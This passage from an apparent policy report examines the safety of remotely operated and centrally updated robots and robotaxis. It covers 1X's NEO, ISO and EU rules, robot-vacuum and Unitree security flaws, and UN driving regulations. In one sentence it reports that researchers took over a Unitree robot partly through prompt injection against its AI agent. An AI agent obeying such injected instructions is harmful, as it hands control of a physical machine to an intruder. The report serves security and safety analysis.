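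A newer system depends more heavily on servers. In January 2026, 1X described a "world model" that takes a written instruction and a picture of the scene and generates a video of NEO carrying out the instruction. Another model works out which movements would produce that video. The instruction goes to an inference server, which executes the action on the robot. Each video took about 11 seconds to compute, TestingCatalog reported, and the first release was mainly for research and internal evaluation. A child could cross a kitchen in 11 seconds, so NEO would need something faster on board to detect changes in the scene. In its April statement, 1X says "safety-critical functions" run on the robot's own computer.

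### Booking an expert

An owner lists and schedules chores in a phone app. If NEO doesn't know a chore, the owner can schedule a session with what 1X calls an Expert, who wears a virtual-reality headset, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. Press accounts describe Experts teleoperating the robot, although the product page's phrase, "remotely supervise," sounds more like advice. Owners can also pilot their NEO from anywhere with a headset and the app.

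The owner has several controls over these sessions:

* **Time.** The app sets the hours in which an operator may take control, according to Ynetnews' *NEO*.
* **Consent.** The owner must approve each connection, AI News reported, and lights in the rings around NEO's ears signal a remote session.
* **Privacy.** 1X promises to blur the faces of people who do not want to appear on video.
* **Place.** Owners can mark rooms as no-go zones.

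The Robot Report describes NEO's no-go zones as places the robot will never go, while Ynetnews describes them as places it may not enter under remote control. Either version would keep an operator out of a bedroom the owner has marked. But an owner who marks the top of the cellar stairs to prevent a fall needs the limit to apply when NEO acts autonomously too.

The sessions also provide training data. 1X trained Redwood on recordings of robots under both human and automatic control. Redwood learns which movements to make only from successful attempts, but failed ones still help it learn to make other predictions, such as where the robot's hands and nearby objects are in the picture. Ynetnews quoted Børnich, the chief executive, as saying that "if we don't have your data, we can't improve the product". An Expert who finishes a chore but leaves the dishwasher door open, where someone could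 trip over it, could therefore pass on the habit to robots whose owners never booked a session, much as one AgiBot's successes change what the others do.

Scheduling protects 1X from surges like the one that overwhelmed Waymo's helpers, because a shortage of Experts would delay appointments for chores rather than leave robots waiting in the road. 1X could still need a large staff. If each of 10,000 owners booked one hour a week, it would need 250 people working 40 hours each, with no breaks between sessions. 1X hopes to be making 100,000 robots a year by the end of 2027, and at that rate of use each year's production would require another 2,500 people. The Robot Report published an argument that 1X should accept this and sell NEO as a platform for remote work, with operators making the decisions and the robot doing the physical work. 1X instead plans to use the sessions to train the policy,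 which would reduce its need for Experts over time.

### One load of laundry

Suppose an owner has booked an Expert to fold laundry at two o'clock and is at work when the session begins. 1X has described the main parts of such a session but not every step, so some details here are inferences.

NEO leaves its charger and walks to the laundry room, where the owner has sent it. Redwood uses the cameras to find the way. Presumably, someone at home could stop the robot by voice, and the owner could stop it through the app. Under "safety", the product page lists the soft body, joints that cannot pinch, a head-injury figure and low-inertia motors, but not an emergency stop button. If the connection fails, Redwood can keep the robot walking, but the owner can no longer watch or stop it from the office.

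The Expert then asks to connect, the owner approves from the office, and the ear lights change. NEO may be holding a basket while the Expert's hands hang at their sides. If the robot copied the Expert's position immediately, it would drop the basket or jerk its arms. A careful designer would make the robot hold still until the Expert's hands match the position of its own. A tester could check this by starting a handover while NEO is mid-step with a full basket, and having the policy and the Expert send conflicting commands.

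During the folding, the Expert sees through NEO's cameras and decides what to pick up, while software on the robot presumably keeps it upright. Delay matters most here, because if 0.3 seconds pass between an event in the room and the robot's response to the Expert, a hand moving at half a metre per second travels 15 centimetres. The hand could reach a toddler's fingers in the basket before the Expert's command to stop took effect. NEO could react sooner to sensors in its hands because their signals don't have to cross the network.

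If the connection breaks, NEO cannot simply switch off as an industrial arm can, because it needs power to stay upright. The robot weighs 66 pounds and its centre of mass is about 85 centimetres above the floor, so a fall would release roughly 250 joules, about as much as an 11-pound weight dropped from 5 metres. Standing still would be safer in the laundry room, but not halfway up the stairs or beside an overflowing sink.

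Returning control to Redwood raises a problem that Brettin, Salem and colleagues found in remotely driven cars. The link may fail in the very situation where the operator was needed because the software couldn't handle it. The problem is milder for NEO, since Redwood can put a shirt down without being able to fold it. But someone has to test whether Redwood can stop the robot safely from the positions in which an Expert might leave it, including bent over a washing machine with an arm inside the drum.

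When the folding is done, the Expert disconnects and Redwood takes control of NEO in a room that the Expert has rearranged. If NEO trips over a basket the Expert left by the door, a recording of the fall will show Redwood in control. An investigator would also need a recording of the minutes before the handover and a record of who was in control at each moment.

### What the standards test

1X plans its first deliveries in the United States, where most household products need no government approval before sale. ISO's international standards are voluntary there, though laboratories can test products against them. The European Union sets legal requirements for machinery but lets manufacturers assess many machines themselves.

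ISO 13482, published in 2014, is the safety standard that fits NEO most closely. It covers personal care robots, including "mobile servant" robots that fetch and carry. The manufacturer identifies hazards such as collisions, falls, trapped fingers and wrong decisions, reduces the risk from each, and checks the result by test, measurement or analysis. The 2014 edition excludes robots that travel faster than 20 kilometres per hour. NEO's listed top running speed is 6.2 metres per second, or about 22 kilometres per hour, so 1X would have to cap the speed for NEO to fall within that scope. ISO has been preparing a revision that covers service robots more broadly.

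ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots. One part covers the robot as its maker supplies it, and the other covers the finished installation, with its tools, fences and workers. Testers check functions such as stopping and limiting speed, and measure how hard the robot can press or strike a worker who shares its space. The standard excludes consumer products in the home. But 1X says its robots already stock parts in its own factory, so the same machine with the same software can come under different rules in a factory and a home.

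Neither standard was written mainly for robots that fall over when the power goes off. ISO 25785-1, still a draft, is meant to fill this gap for industrial mobile robots that must keep adjusting to stay upright, on legs or wheels, but it will not cover homes. The engineering association IEEE began studying safety rules for humanoids in 2024. The Robot Report wrote then that the review would take a year and that any approved standard would take at least another year.

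The EU's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 replaces a 2006 directive and applies from January 20, 2027. It is law, and it covers machines for homes as well as factories. If 1X brings NEO to Europe as part of its planned expansion from 2027, the robot will presumably have to comply. The table compares how the four texts treat the features that distinguish NEO from an ordinary appliance.

| Text | Remote control | Learned behaviour | Software changed after sale |
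|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 (2014) | Designers must consider remote commands as a source of hazards | Wrong autonomous decisions must not create unacceptable risk, but there is no special test for learned policies | No procedure for over-the-air updates to a policy |
| ISO 10218 (2025) | A person using local control must be protected from commands sent from elsewhere | No special test; safety functions must work whatever the task program does | Changes to an installation call for a new look at its risks |
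| ISO 25785-1 (draft) | Not settled before publication | Not settled before publication | Not settled before publication |
| EU Machinery Regulation | A failed link must not create a hazard, and a remotely controlled mobile machine must stop if its driver loses control | An outside body must assess certain self-evolving systems that perform safety functions | Some changes count as a "substantial modification" and need a new assessment |

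The European rule on learned behaviour depends on what the learning is for. If NEO relied on Redwood to recognise a child and keep its hands away, a learned system would be performing a safety function. If it instead relied on padding and fixed motor limits for safety, Redwood's mistakes in folding laundry wouldn't affect the safety function. Lawyers could also argue over whether Redwood is "self-evolving", because 1X trains new versions centrally and sends them out. Redwood therefore doesn't rewrite itself in the home, but the robot's behaviour still changes with experience.

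### When an update makes a new machine

Under the EU regulation, a physical or digital change made after sale is a "substantial modification" only if it meets three conditions. The manufacturer must not have foreseen or planned it. It must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. And it must require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties and must reassess the affected machine.

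If another company, without 1X's involvement, sold an add-on that enabled NEO to lift children into high chairs, the add-on would create a new hazard, and NEO would probably need additional protection against toppling under the load. That company would then have to assess the modified robot as if it had made the robot itself.

1X advertises NEO as a robot that "grows in abilities with every software update". Because 1X plans for its own updates to change NEO's behaviour, it will probably argue that they are not substantial modifications. Even an update that made NEO open the front door more readily might not count as one under the last test, because it would not require a guard, a protective device or a stronger leg.

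The regulation partly closes this gap before sale, because a manufacturer's first risk assessment must cover foreseeable hazards from the way a self-evolving machine is meant to develop. The machine must also keep a record of interventions and of safety software versions for five years after each upload, which would help an investigator find out which version was running. But the regulation doesn't require anyone outside 1X to test each new policy before 10,000 robots receive it.

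Much then depends on 1X's internal checks. 1X uses a form of its world model to predict the results of a policy's actions, which lets engineers compare policies in a fraction of the time real trials would take and find bad ones early. But if the model wrongly predicts that a cup will stay upright, 1X could choose a policy that gives every NEO the same clumsy movement, so it still needs some trials with real cups.

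### Limits that hold whoever is in control

The strongest case for certifying NEO alone is that some of its physical properties stay the same whoever or whatever controls it. The robot weighs 66 pounds whether Redwood, an Expert or the owner is moving it, and if its motors cannot push harder than a certain force, no command can make them. A laboratory could measure that force on one robot, and the result would outlast any evaluation of software or staff because it would still apply to a new policy, a new operator or even an intruder who had taken over the connection.

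The model behind the industrial contact limits shows how this works. It treats a collision as two masses with a spring between them. The highest safe speed at contact is

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \mu = \left(\frac{1}{m_H} + \frac{1}{m_R}\right)^{-1}$$

$F_{\max}$ is the highest permitted force, $k$ is the stiffness of the body part, $m_H$ is its effective mass and $m_R$ is the effective mass of the moving robot part. For a brief blow to an adult worker's chest, the model uses 280 newtons for $F_{\max}$, 25,000 newtons per metre for $k$ and 40 kilograms for $m_H$. If we assume that the moving part of NEO's arm has an effective mass of 2 kilograms, the highest safe speed would be about 1.3 metres per second.

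1X lists a top hand speed of 8 metres per second. Without padding, the same arm at that speed would strike with about 1,700 newtons, six times the force limit. Padding alone could not reduce the force enough, because the padding and chest together would have to compress by more than 40 centimetres. NEO would therefore need a speed limit near people. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) describes a soft robot that moves slowly, so 1X may well limit its speed in practice. A home would also need stricter limits than a factory because children and frail people live there.

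1X's head-injury figure is more encouraging but also incomplete. The company lists a Head Injury Criterion below 250, a score that combines the strength and duration of the head's acceleration. A score of 250 equals roughly 49 times the acceleration of gravity for 15 milliseconds, and American car crash rules allow 700 over that interval. 1X doesn't specify on the page whether the blow came from a hand, an elbow or the whole robot falling over. The criterion also covers only impact, so it doesn't measure the steady pressure of a robot lying on someone who cannot get up.

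An update cannot make NEO heavier or remove its padding, but it could raise a speed limit stored in ordinary software. A certificate for the machine would be much stronger if a separate on-board controller enforced the limits and neither an Expert nor a routine update could change them. A tester could then send the most violent commands possible through every control route and measure the resulting motion and force at the hands.

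1X also restricts which objects NEO handles. Børnich has said that it does not pick up very heavy, hot or sharp things, Road to VR reported. The motors can detect weight and a sensor could detect heat, but a kitchen knife is light, so either the software or the Expert has to recognise it. NEO could cut someone with a knife even while moving slowly and pressing gently, so the force limit that protects a child from its bare plastic hand would do little if that hand held a blade.

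Opening the front door, one of the first functions 1X promised, is even harder to make safe with physical limits. The robot turns the handle and pulls just as gently whether the visitor is the owner's mother or a burglar, so a force sensor can't distinguish between them. NEO could also harm people without touching them, by bringing an ill person the wrong pills or turning off the lights while someone is on the stairs.

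A NEO head can control devices in a house without the rest of the robot. Koetsier describes a video in which a detached head, rejected as a factory defect, started a film on the television when asked. 1X employees have been using such heads to control other devices at home. A head without arms would pass any test of gripping force, but it could still let a burglar in if it could control the front-door lock.

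ISO 13482 addresses wrong decisions, so an evaluator could use it to examine Redwood's decisions about whom to let in. If an Expert wrongly opens the door, however, a person at 1X made the mistake. Preventing it depends on how the company trains its operators, what they can see of the visitor, and whether they have to ask the owner before opening the door.

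## Security flaws that exposed many robots at once

When a company lets people operate robots over the internet, its servers need to check who is sending a command and which robots that person may control. In February 2026, a man in Barcelona gained access to thousands of strangers' robot vacuums because their maker, the Chinese drone company DJI, had not done the second check properly. Five months earlier, researchers had disclosed a flaw in walking robots from another Chinese company, Unitree, that could let an attack spread by radio from one robot to the next without a server. An evaluator who examined only the robots' links to a cloud controller would have missed this flaw.

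### DJI's servers and 7,000 vacuums

Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum with a game controller. He used an AI coding assistant to build an app that logged in to DJI's servers as the owner of one vacuum, but roughly 7,000 vacuums responded, according to The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*.

In a demonstration for the news site on February 10, Azdoufal's laptop listed 6,700 DJI devices in 24 countries within nine minutes. Including DJI's portable power stations, which used the same servers, the total passed 10,000. A journalist gave him the serial number of a Romo that a colleague was reviewing. Azdoufal could see that it was cleaning the living room and had 80% battery left, and within minutes he had an accurate floor plan of the colleague's home.

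Azdoufal said he could also drive vacuums remotely and watch and listen through them, and that he had tested this with a friend. DJI had blocked those functions before the demonstration, so The Verge confirmed the floor plans and status reports but not the remote driving of strangers' robots.

DJI says it found the fault in late January during an internal review. It installed a first fix on February 8 but missed some servers, which it fixed on February 10. About half an hour before the demonstration, its spokesperson had told The Verge that the issue was already resolved. The exposure therefore lasted about two weeks after DJI knew of it. The total may have been much longer, since the Romo launched in Europe in October 2025, according to DroneXL (2026). The fix required no action from owners. Azdoufal said that other flaws remained, including one that The Verge considered too serious to describe.

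DJI later wrote in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that it had found no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data, and it listed three security certifications that the Romo held. If laboratories awarded them before February, their tests either left out the servers' permissions or missed the fault. A laboratory could have taken a Romo apart and found nothing wrong, because the fault was on the servers.

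A similar flaw in Shark vacuums, made by the American company SharkNinja, exposed far more machines for longer. A researcher who calls himself tokay0 found that the digital certificate from one vacuum could be used to command others through the cloud, according to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*. Over 24 hours he saw about 1.5 million serial numbers in one cloud region, and 673,816 of those devices responded to a harmless probe. He took control only of vacuums he had bought. He reported the flaw on March 1, 2026, and SharkNinja fixed it on July 20 (Rogerson, 2026, *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*). That fix, too, was entirely on the company's side of the cloud.

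### Unitree robots that could infect each other

Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed the Unitree flaw on September 20, 2025. It affected the Go2 and B2 four-legged robots and the G1 and H1 humanoids, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. The flaw was in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up a robot's Wi-Fi. The robots all used the same built-in secret, so anyone who learned it could take complete control of any robot within Bluetooth range. A hijacked robot could then find and take over others nearby, "creating a robot botnet that spreads without user intervention," the researchers wrote. A botnet is a group of hijacked machines under one person's control.

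*CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an advisory from AHA!, a hackers' group in Austin, Texas, describes the flaw as present on every Go2, G1, H1 and B2 with the firmware, or built-in software, of the time, but does not estimate the number of robots. In their published demonstration, the researchers only made a robot restart, but Makris said an intruder could steal data or block firmware updates. He was also worried about a Go2 that police in Nottinghamshire, England, were testing.

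The researchers had first contacted Unitree on May 14. In July the company indicated that a fix might take years, and then it stopped replying. On September 29, after the disclosure, it announced that it had "completed the majority of the fixes" and would send them out soon. AHA! found on October 7 that recent updates had not fixed the flaw, so it had remained for at least 146 days after the first warning.

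In August 2026, another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, published a new attack that takes over the G1 through Bluetooth. It could also spread from robot to robot, although he tested this on only two robots in one room. Unitree responded much faster this time, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). The company repaired a related fault in its cloud service in July and released firmware on September 1 that reportedly blocks the attack.

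### With and without a centre

The two structures call for different repairs and put different groups of owners at risk.

| | Through the maker's servers (DJI, Shark) | From robot to robot (Unitree, 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Robots within reach | Any robot connected to the same servers | Any robot with the flaw in radio range of a hijacked one |
| Effect of switching off the servers | Ends the access | Does not stop the spread, and may delay repairs |
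| Place of the repair | The servers | Every robot |

An intruder on DJI's servers could reach a vacuum in another country as easily as one next door. A robot-to-robot infection depends on how close together the robots are. Suppose each hijacked robot infects $R$ others on average before someone isolates or repairs it. If $R$ is below 1, one infection leads on average to

$$N = 1 + R + R^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

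hijacked robots, including the first. That makes two robots if $R$ is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. Above 1, the infection can keep growing until it runs out of robots in range. Robots in separate houses may rarely come close enough to infect each other, whereas robots in one warehouse may be in range all day. An evaluator would therefore need to know where the robots are and how quickly someone would notice a hijacked one.

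The robots at risk may also belong to different fleets. Makris's police robot and a university's G1 may have no operator, staff or server in common, yet one could infect the other if they came near each other at a trade fair. An evaluation of the police force's robots, even one that included its staff and network, would miss the university's. Evaluating all the robots that share the vulnerable software would work better, but it would have to cover several models. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, lists the same flaw in firmware up to version 1.4.4 on the humanoids and up to 1.1.8 on the four-legged robots.

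Unitree's cloud management service also had a flaw, which Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao used to take over any G1 robot connected to the internet, according to the programme of a December 2025 hackers' congress run by CCC. Fixing either this flaw or the Bluetooth flaw would have left the other in place.

### The power to command every robot

Operators can't give up the power to command all their robots, because they need it for urgent repairs. Waymo used that power in June to correct nearly 4,000 cars in two weeks. But anyone who steals or misuses it can reach the same machines, which may then all do something dangerous at once even though every sensor, motor and policy is working as designed. A fallback that starts only when the connection is lost would not help, just as it would not help with a faulty map sent to all of Baidu's cars.

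False updates are another way to misuse this power. In February 2026, the US government's National Vulnerability Database recorded a flaw that could cause all current Unitree products to accept altered firmware as genuine.

A company can limit the damage by restricting how many robots one login or update can reach at once. An employee who helps one robot at a time doesn't need a login that works on all of them. If servers allowed each login to command at most five new robots an hour, a thief with one stolen login could reach at most 120 in a day. An update has to reach every robot eventually, but the company can send it to 1% of them first and wait a day before continuing, which would also catch some accidental errors.

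These limits also matter for a company's own staff. The Verge asked what would stop a DJI employee from looking into a customer's home. An employee with a valid login does not need to break in, so a test that covers only intruders could miss misuse by staff.

### Which servers count as part of the product

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for connected products and treats some server software as part of the product. It is separate from the machinery rules that NEO would face in Europe. Its definitions, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 3 Definitions* (2024), cover a hardware or software product "and its remote data processing solutions". Remote data processing has to meet three conditions:

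* The processing happens at a distance.
* The manufacturer designed and developed the software, or someone else did so under its responsibility.
* Without the processing, the product could not perform one of its functions.

The last condition covers more than a robot's main job. A Romo may be able to clean a floor without DJI's servers, but its owner needs them to watch its live video from another city. The software that relays the video would therefore appear to be part of the product. A manufacturer's cloud inference software would also appear to be part of the product if the robots could not choose their movements without it.

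The definition applies less clearly to other parts of a cloud controller. A training server determines the robots' next policy, but it may fall outside the definition because robots with their own copies of a policy can work without it. Dispatch software that a warehouse company wrote for another firm's robots may also fall outside, because the robots' manufacturer is not responsible for it. The definition covers data processing, so it would include the program a remote worker uses to move a robot, but not the worker's training or judgment.

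Manufacturers also rent computers and software from cloud companies. DIGITALEUROPE's *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing under the CRA* (2025), a paper from an industry association, argued that general-purpose cloud services should not count as part of the product because another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, typically covers them. In the Shark case, the vacuums used Amazon's cloud, but the faulty permissions were SharkNinja's. Leaving out Amazon's general service would be reasonable as long as SharkNinja remained responsible for its own settings. According to the law firm Noerr, the European Commission published guidance on July 27, 2026, that includes use cases for remote data processing.

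Most of the Act's obligations apply from December 11, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), but reporting duties began on September 11, 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident must send a warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours, according to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026). For a vulnerability, the final report is due within 14 days after a fix is available.

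These duties came too late for the DJI, Shark and 2025 Unitree flaws, and might not have applied to them anyway. *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026) quotes the Act as requiring "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has abused a vulnerability before it counts as actively exploited. The number of robots a flaw could expose is not enough to make it reportable on that ground. Azdoufal was trying to drive his own vacuum, and Makris and Finisterre were trying to get a flaw fixed. However, DJI told The Verge that there were a "handful of potential exceptions" to the researchers' activity, and one malicious intruder among them could have triggered the duty. A company might also have to report such an exposure as a severe incident.

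### Security audits and tests of behaviour

Some readers will object that these flaws are a matter for security auditors and have little to do with how robots behave. In *Hacking a Robot Vacuum*, the security expert Schneier (2026) treated the DJI case as nothing new: "The IoT is horribly insecure, but we already knew that." (IoT, the internet of things, means everyday devices with network connections.) The same servers exposed DJI's power stations, which don't move, and the repair did not change how a Romo cleans. A tester could have watched one vacuum for a year without learning anything about the servers' permissions.

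The objection is right that security specialists should look for most of these flaws. The Robotic Hacking Community, which launched a database of robot vulnerabilities in December 2026, judged that 81 of 255 robot-specific records could have serious physical safety effects, Modern Robotics & A.I. reported. Security specialists could presumably handle most of the other 174 without a robot tester.

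For those 81, a security audit leaves out much of what a safety evaluator needs. AHA! estimated the severity of the Unitree flaw at 7.3 out of 10 for all four models, from a dog-sized robot to a full-size humanoid. That score reflects how easily an intruder can get in and how much of the computer they control. It doesn't measure how hard the robot could hit someone, or whether it would stop for a child in its path while obeying an intruder. Someone has to test both on the robot itself, as with NEO's speed and force limits.

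A robot's behaviour can also be a security flaw. Qu, Xu and Xiao took control of a Unitree robot partly by attacking its AI agent with prompt injection, which means slipping instructions into the material a language model processes. An audit of only passwords and permissions would miss that weakness, and so would behaviour tests that used only friendly requests.

The two kinds of specialist could start with a joint test on two robots. They would log in as the owner of one, try to command the other through the servers and by radio, and measure what it does if it obeys. tokay0 needed only vacuums he had bought to show that one Shark could command another, and Laflamme needed only two robots in a room. To find out how many other robots are exposed, the testers would need the company's records of connected robots and software versions. They would also need to know where robots from different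 owners come within radio range of each other.

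## The 2026 United Nations rules and Britain's split between vehicle and operator

On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for vehicles that can do all of their own driving. The rules combine approval of a vehicle type with an audit of its manufacturer, so they cover more than a test of one machine would. But their first version leaves out remote assistance, the service that ran short in San Francisco. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead makes a licensed operator responsible for problems during a driverless journey.

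### Two treaties and two timetables

The forum, known as WP.29, adopted two closely related texts because its members belong to different treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for places that approve vehicles before sale, such as Japan, South Korea and the European Union, which recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for a group that includes Canada, China and the United States. It binds a country only once that country writes it into its own law, as Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith explain in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A country that decides not to adopt it must give WP.29 its reasons in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

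In June, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules would take effect in about a month, but Regulation 185 is taking longer. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of it on July 30, and it will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object within six months of the notice.

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, says the United States "almost certainly will not" copy the global text into its own rules. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance instead. The guidance may include chapters on remote assistance and fleet operations, and the agency is taking comments until July 31, 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), an online index of UN vehicle documents. So neither UN text is likely to bind Waymo in San Francisco, though both show what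 a regulator could ask of such a company.

### What a manufacturer has to show

Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, trucks and some light four-wheeled vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A company that wants approval for a new robotaxi model first needs a safety management system, meaning procedures for finding hazards, deciding who deals with them and checking that the remedies work. The procedures must cover the vehicle's whole life, from development through service, and independent auditors examine them periodically. According to Sandhu and colleagues, the duties also extend to suppliers, software developers and service providers.

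The company then writes a safety case arguing that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, using evidence from simulation, closed tracks and public roads. A late amendment requires the company to document the scope and limits of each set of simulation tools (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). Officials can run their own tests to check the company's claims. Draft guidance would also let them test in simulation and in conditions the system was not designed for (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

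After approval, the company monitors its vehicles on the road. It must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Reportable events include collisions, cybersecurity incidents, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the intended conditions. A car that waits ten minutes at a dark traffic light and then drives on doesn't obviously fit any of these categories.

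The rules set few numerical pass marks. One requirement that Sidley quotes is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", where ADS stands for automated driving system. Japan's representative told WP.29 that the texts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). This flexibility is useful for fleets, because a safety case can cover a surge in requests for help that no standard track test includes. However, such a surge may go unexamined unless the company or an official thinks of it.

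The main benchmark is a "competent and careful human driver". This works well for one car at one junction but has no obvious equivalent for a fleet, because a hundred careful human drivers do not all stop at once for the same reason. The draft regulation also bars unreasonable disruption of traffic. Britain proposed guidance clarifying that normal behaviour, such as waiting to turn across oncoming cars, does not break that rule. A ten-minute wait at a dark traffic signal presumably would, but a test of one car would not reveal the problem.

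Monitoring has a similar weakness if it measures only how each car drives. At an October 2026 meeting, the European Commission presented research on early warning signs, tested on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Following distance distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. These measures could identify a robotaxi that drives too close to other cars, but they would not have given warning of the problem during the San Francisco blackout, because a car waiting for a helper can keep a safe distance. The share of helpers who were already busy would have been a useful early sign.

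The rules on stopping are relevant to the Wuhan failure. They use the term "mitigated risk condition" for roughly what J3016 calls a minimal risk condition. Under an SAE proposal on the guidance, every type of system must aim to stop in a safe place that complies with traffic rules (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026)). But a Canadian proposal lists "stopped in lane" among the possible resting positions, alongside the shoulder and a parking spot. The experts postponed deciding what to do when where a car stops contributes to a later collision. Such collisions have already happened in Wuhan, where drivers ran into stationary robotaxis. China's own standard, which builds on the UN draft (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)), is stricter on where a Level 4 car may stop.

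One authority may audit the company while another approves its vehicle. A proposal discussed in September 2026 would require a single authority to do both. Industry groups objected that authorities would then have to approve the same management system two or three times. Their concern about cost is reasonable, but an authority that reviewed both the company and the vehicle could notice, for example, that the vehicle is designed to wait for helpers the company has not hired.

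### Where the driving system ends

Whether an approval includes servers and helpers depends partly on what counts as an automated driving system. FAME's *Automated driving system (ADS)* (2024) gives a widely used definition, "hardware and software that are collectively capable" of performing the whole driving task on a sustained basis in particular conditions. The hardware does not have to be inside the vehicle. If a car's policy ran on remote servers, the definition would include them, because the car could not drive without them. It would exclude the servers that train the next policy, because the car can drive without those, and it would exclude helpers, because they are neither hardware nor software.

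Under Regulation 185, however, authorities approve motor vehicles "with regard to their Automated Driving Systems". An authority would find it hard to treat rented servers in another country as part of a vehicle type, since their owner might replace them at any time.

Remote drivers have a clearer status. The global text defines a driver as a human user who performs part or all of the driving task, according to Newly Possible's *Automated Driving Roles*. A remote driver would therefore be a user of the system rather than part of it.

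The rules are least clear about people who only advise. Regulation 185 refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Remote termination means disabling the driving features from a distance until someone lifts the block, and Sandhu and colleagues report that every vehicle must allow it. An intruder could misuse this way of stopping cars, as they could any other command that reaches a whole fleet.

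In May 2026, the working group listed remote assistance and connectivity among the subjects that the first version had not addressed. It had also failed to agree on definitions of the regulation's phrases "remote intervention" and "remote interaction". A later proposal, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, uses both phrases to mean that the system needs support for "tactical functions" while still performing the entire driving task.

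That explanation is hard to reconcile with the definition of the driving task, also recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, as the "real-time operational and tactical functions" needed to operate a vehicle. Tactical functions include choosing a lane and deciding when to cross a junction, and a system that needs help with some of them may not be performing them all. One answer is that a helper supplies information and the car still makes the decision, as when a Waymo rejects a suggested path. This is less convincing for the confirmation checks in San Francisco, because a car that sent one did not cross until a helper had dealt with it. The British standards body BSI (2023), by contrast, excludes the driving task, fallback and immediate safety-critical interventions from remote assistance.

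Under draft guidance on police instructions, a vehicle's approval could also depend on remote staff. The vehicle must have ways to detect and respond to instructions such as "pull over" or "move out of the way", and the manufacturer may use remote intervention to do so. A manufacturer that chose this option would be relying on its staff to meet a requirement for the vehicle, so an official could reasonably ask how many staff handle these instructions and how quickly they respond.

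Britain addressed the larger gap in October 2026 by proposing to sort remote support into remote assistance, remote driving, remote termination and "remote fleet management". The proposal separates the first two much as J3016 does. In remote fleet management, staff observe vehicles without driving them.

The British paper also suggests possible new requirements for how a driving system performs when the support it expects does not arrive. Such a requirement would apply to a robotaxi waiting at a dark traffic signal. A new working group is due to first meet on December 7, 2026, and has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals, so any rule could come more than three years after the blackout. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the motoring federation FIA, calls the current texts "the beginning of an evolving regulatory framework".

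### Learning in the car and learning at the centre

Sandhu and colleagues report that the framework assumes driving software will not learn in the vehicle in a way that changes its behaviour in real time. They also call this a prohibition, which would be stronger than an assumption. Either would preserve the reasoning behind type approval. If every car learned from its own journeys, the cars would gradually diverge, and testing one would become a poorer guide to the rest.

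Central learning, like that of AgiBot's robots, avoids that problem because every car receives the same new version. The fleet still learns, even though no individual car learns while driving. By early 2021, UN experts were distinguishing continuous learning in an individual vehicle from learning across a fleet (GlobalAutoRegs). The assumption about learning in the vehicle leaves open how far the central version can change before an approval no longer describes it.

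Much of the answer depends on an older rule, UN Regulation 156, which took effect in January 2021. It also requires checks on both the company and the vehicle. A manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its software update management system, meaning its procedures for preparing and delivering updates. An authority separately checks that the vehicle type can receive updates safely.

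Before a company sends out an update, those procedures must establish which vehicles will receive it, whether it suits their equipment, and which other systems depend on the software. The company also assesses whether the change affects anything an authority has approved. If it does, the company must take it to the authority, which may extend the existing approval or require a new one. The vehicle must check that an update is genuine. If a wireless installation fails, the vehicle must restore the old version or put itself in a safe state.

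Regulation 156 also provides for an identifier, the RXSWIN, for the software relevant to a particular approval. The X is the regulation's number, so the identifier for Regulation 79, on steering, is R79SWIN. The manufacturer must change the identifier when an update leads to an extended or new approval, but need not change it for smaller updates. Two cars can therefore show the same identifier while running different releases. An investigator who wanted to know why only one of them entered a closed lane would need the manufacturer's own detailed version records, which Regulation 156 requires it to keep.

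Learned software makes it harder to judge which changes are small. An engineer who corrects the speed limit for one type of road in a conventional program can usually show that the braking code has not changed, but retraining a single large model on pictures of traffic cones may also alter how the car responds to school buses. In October 2026, Japan raised related concerns about "end-to-end" systems, in which one AI model performs the whole driving task. It said that it is difficult to see how such a model reaches a decision and to find the cause of an accident.

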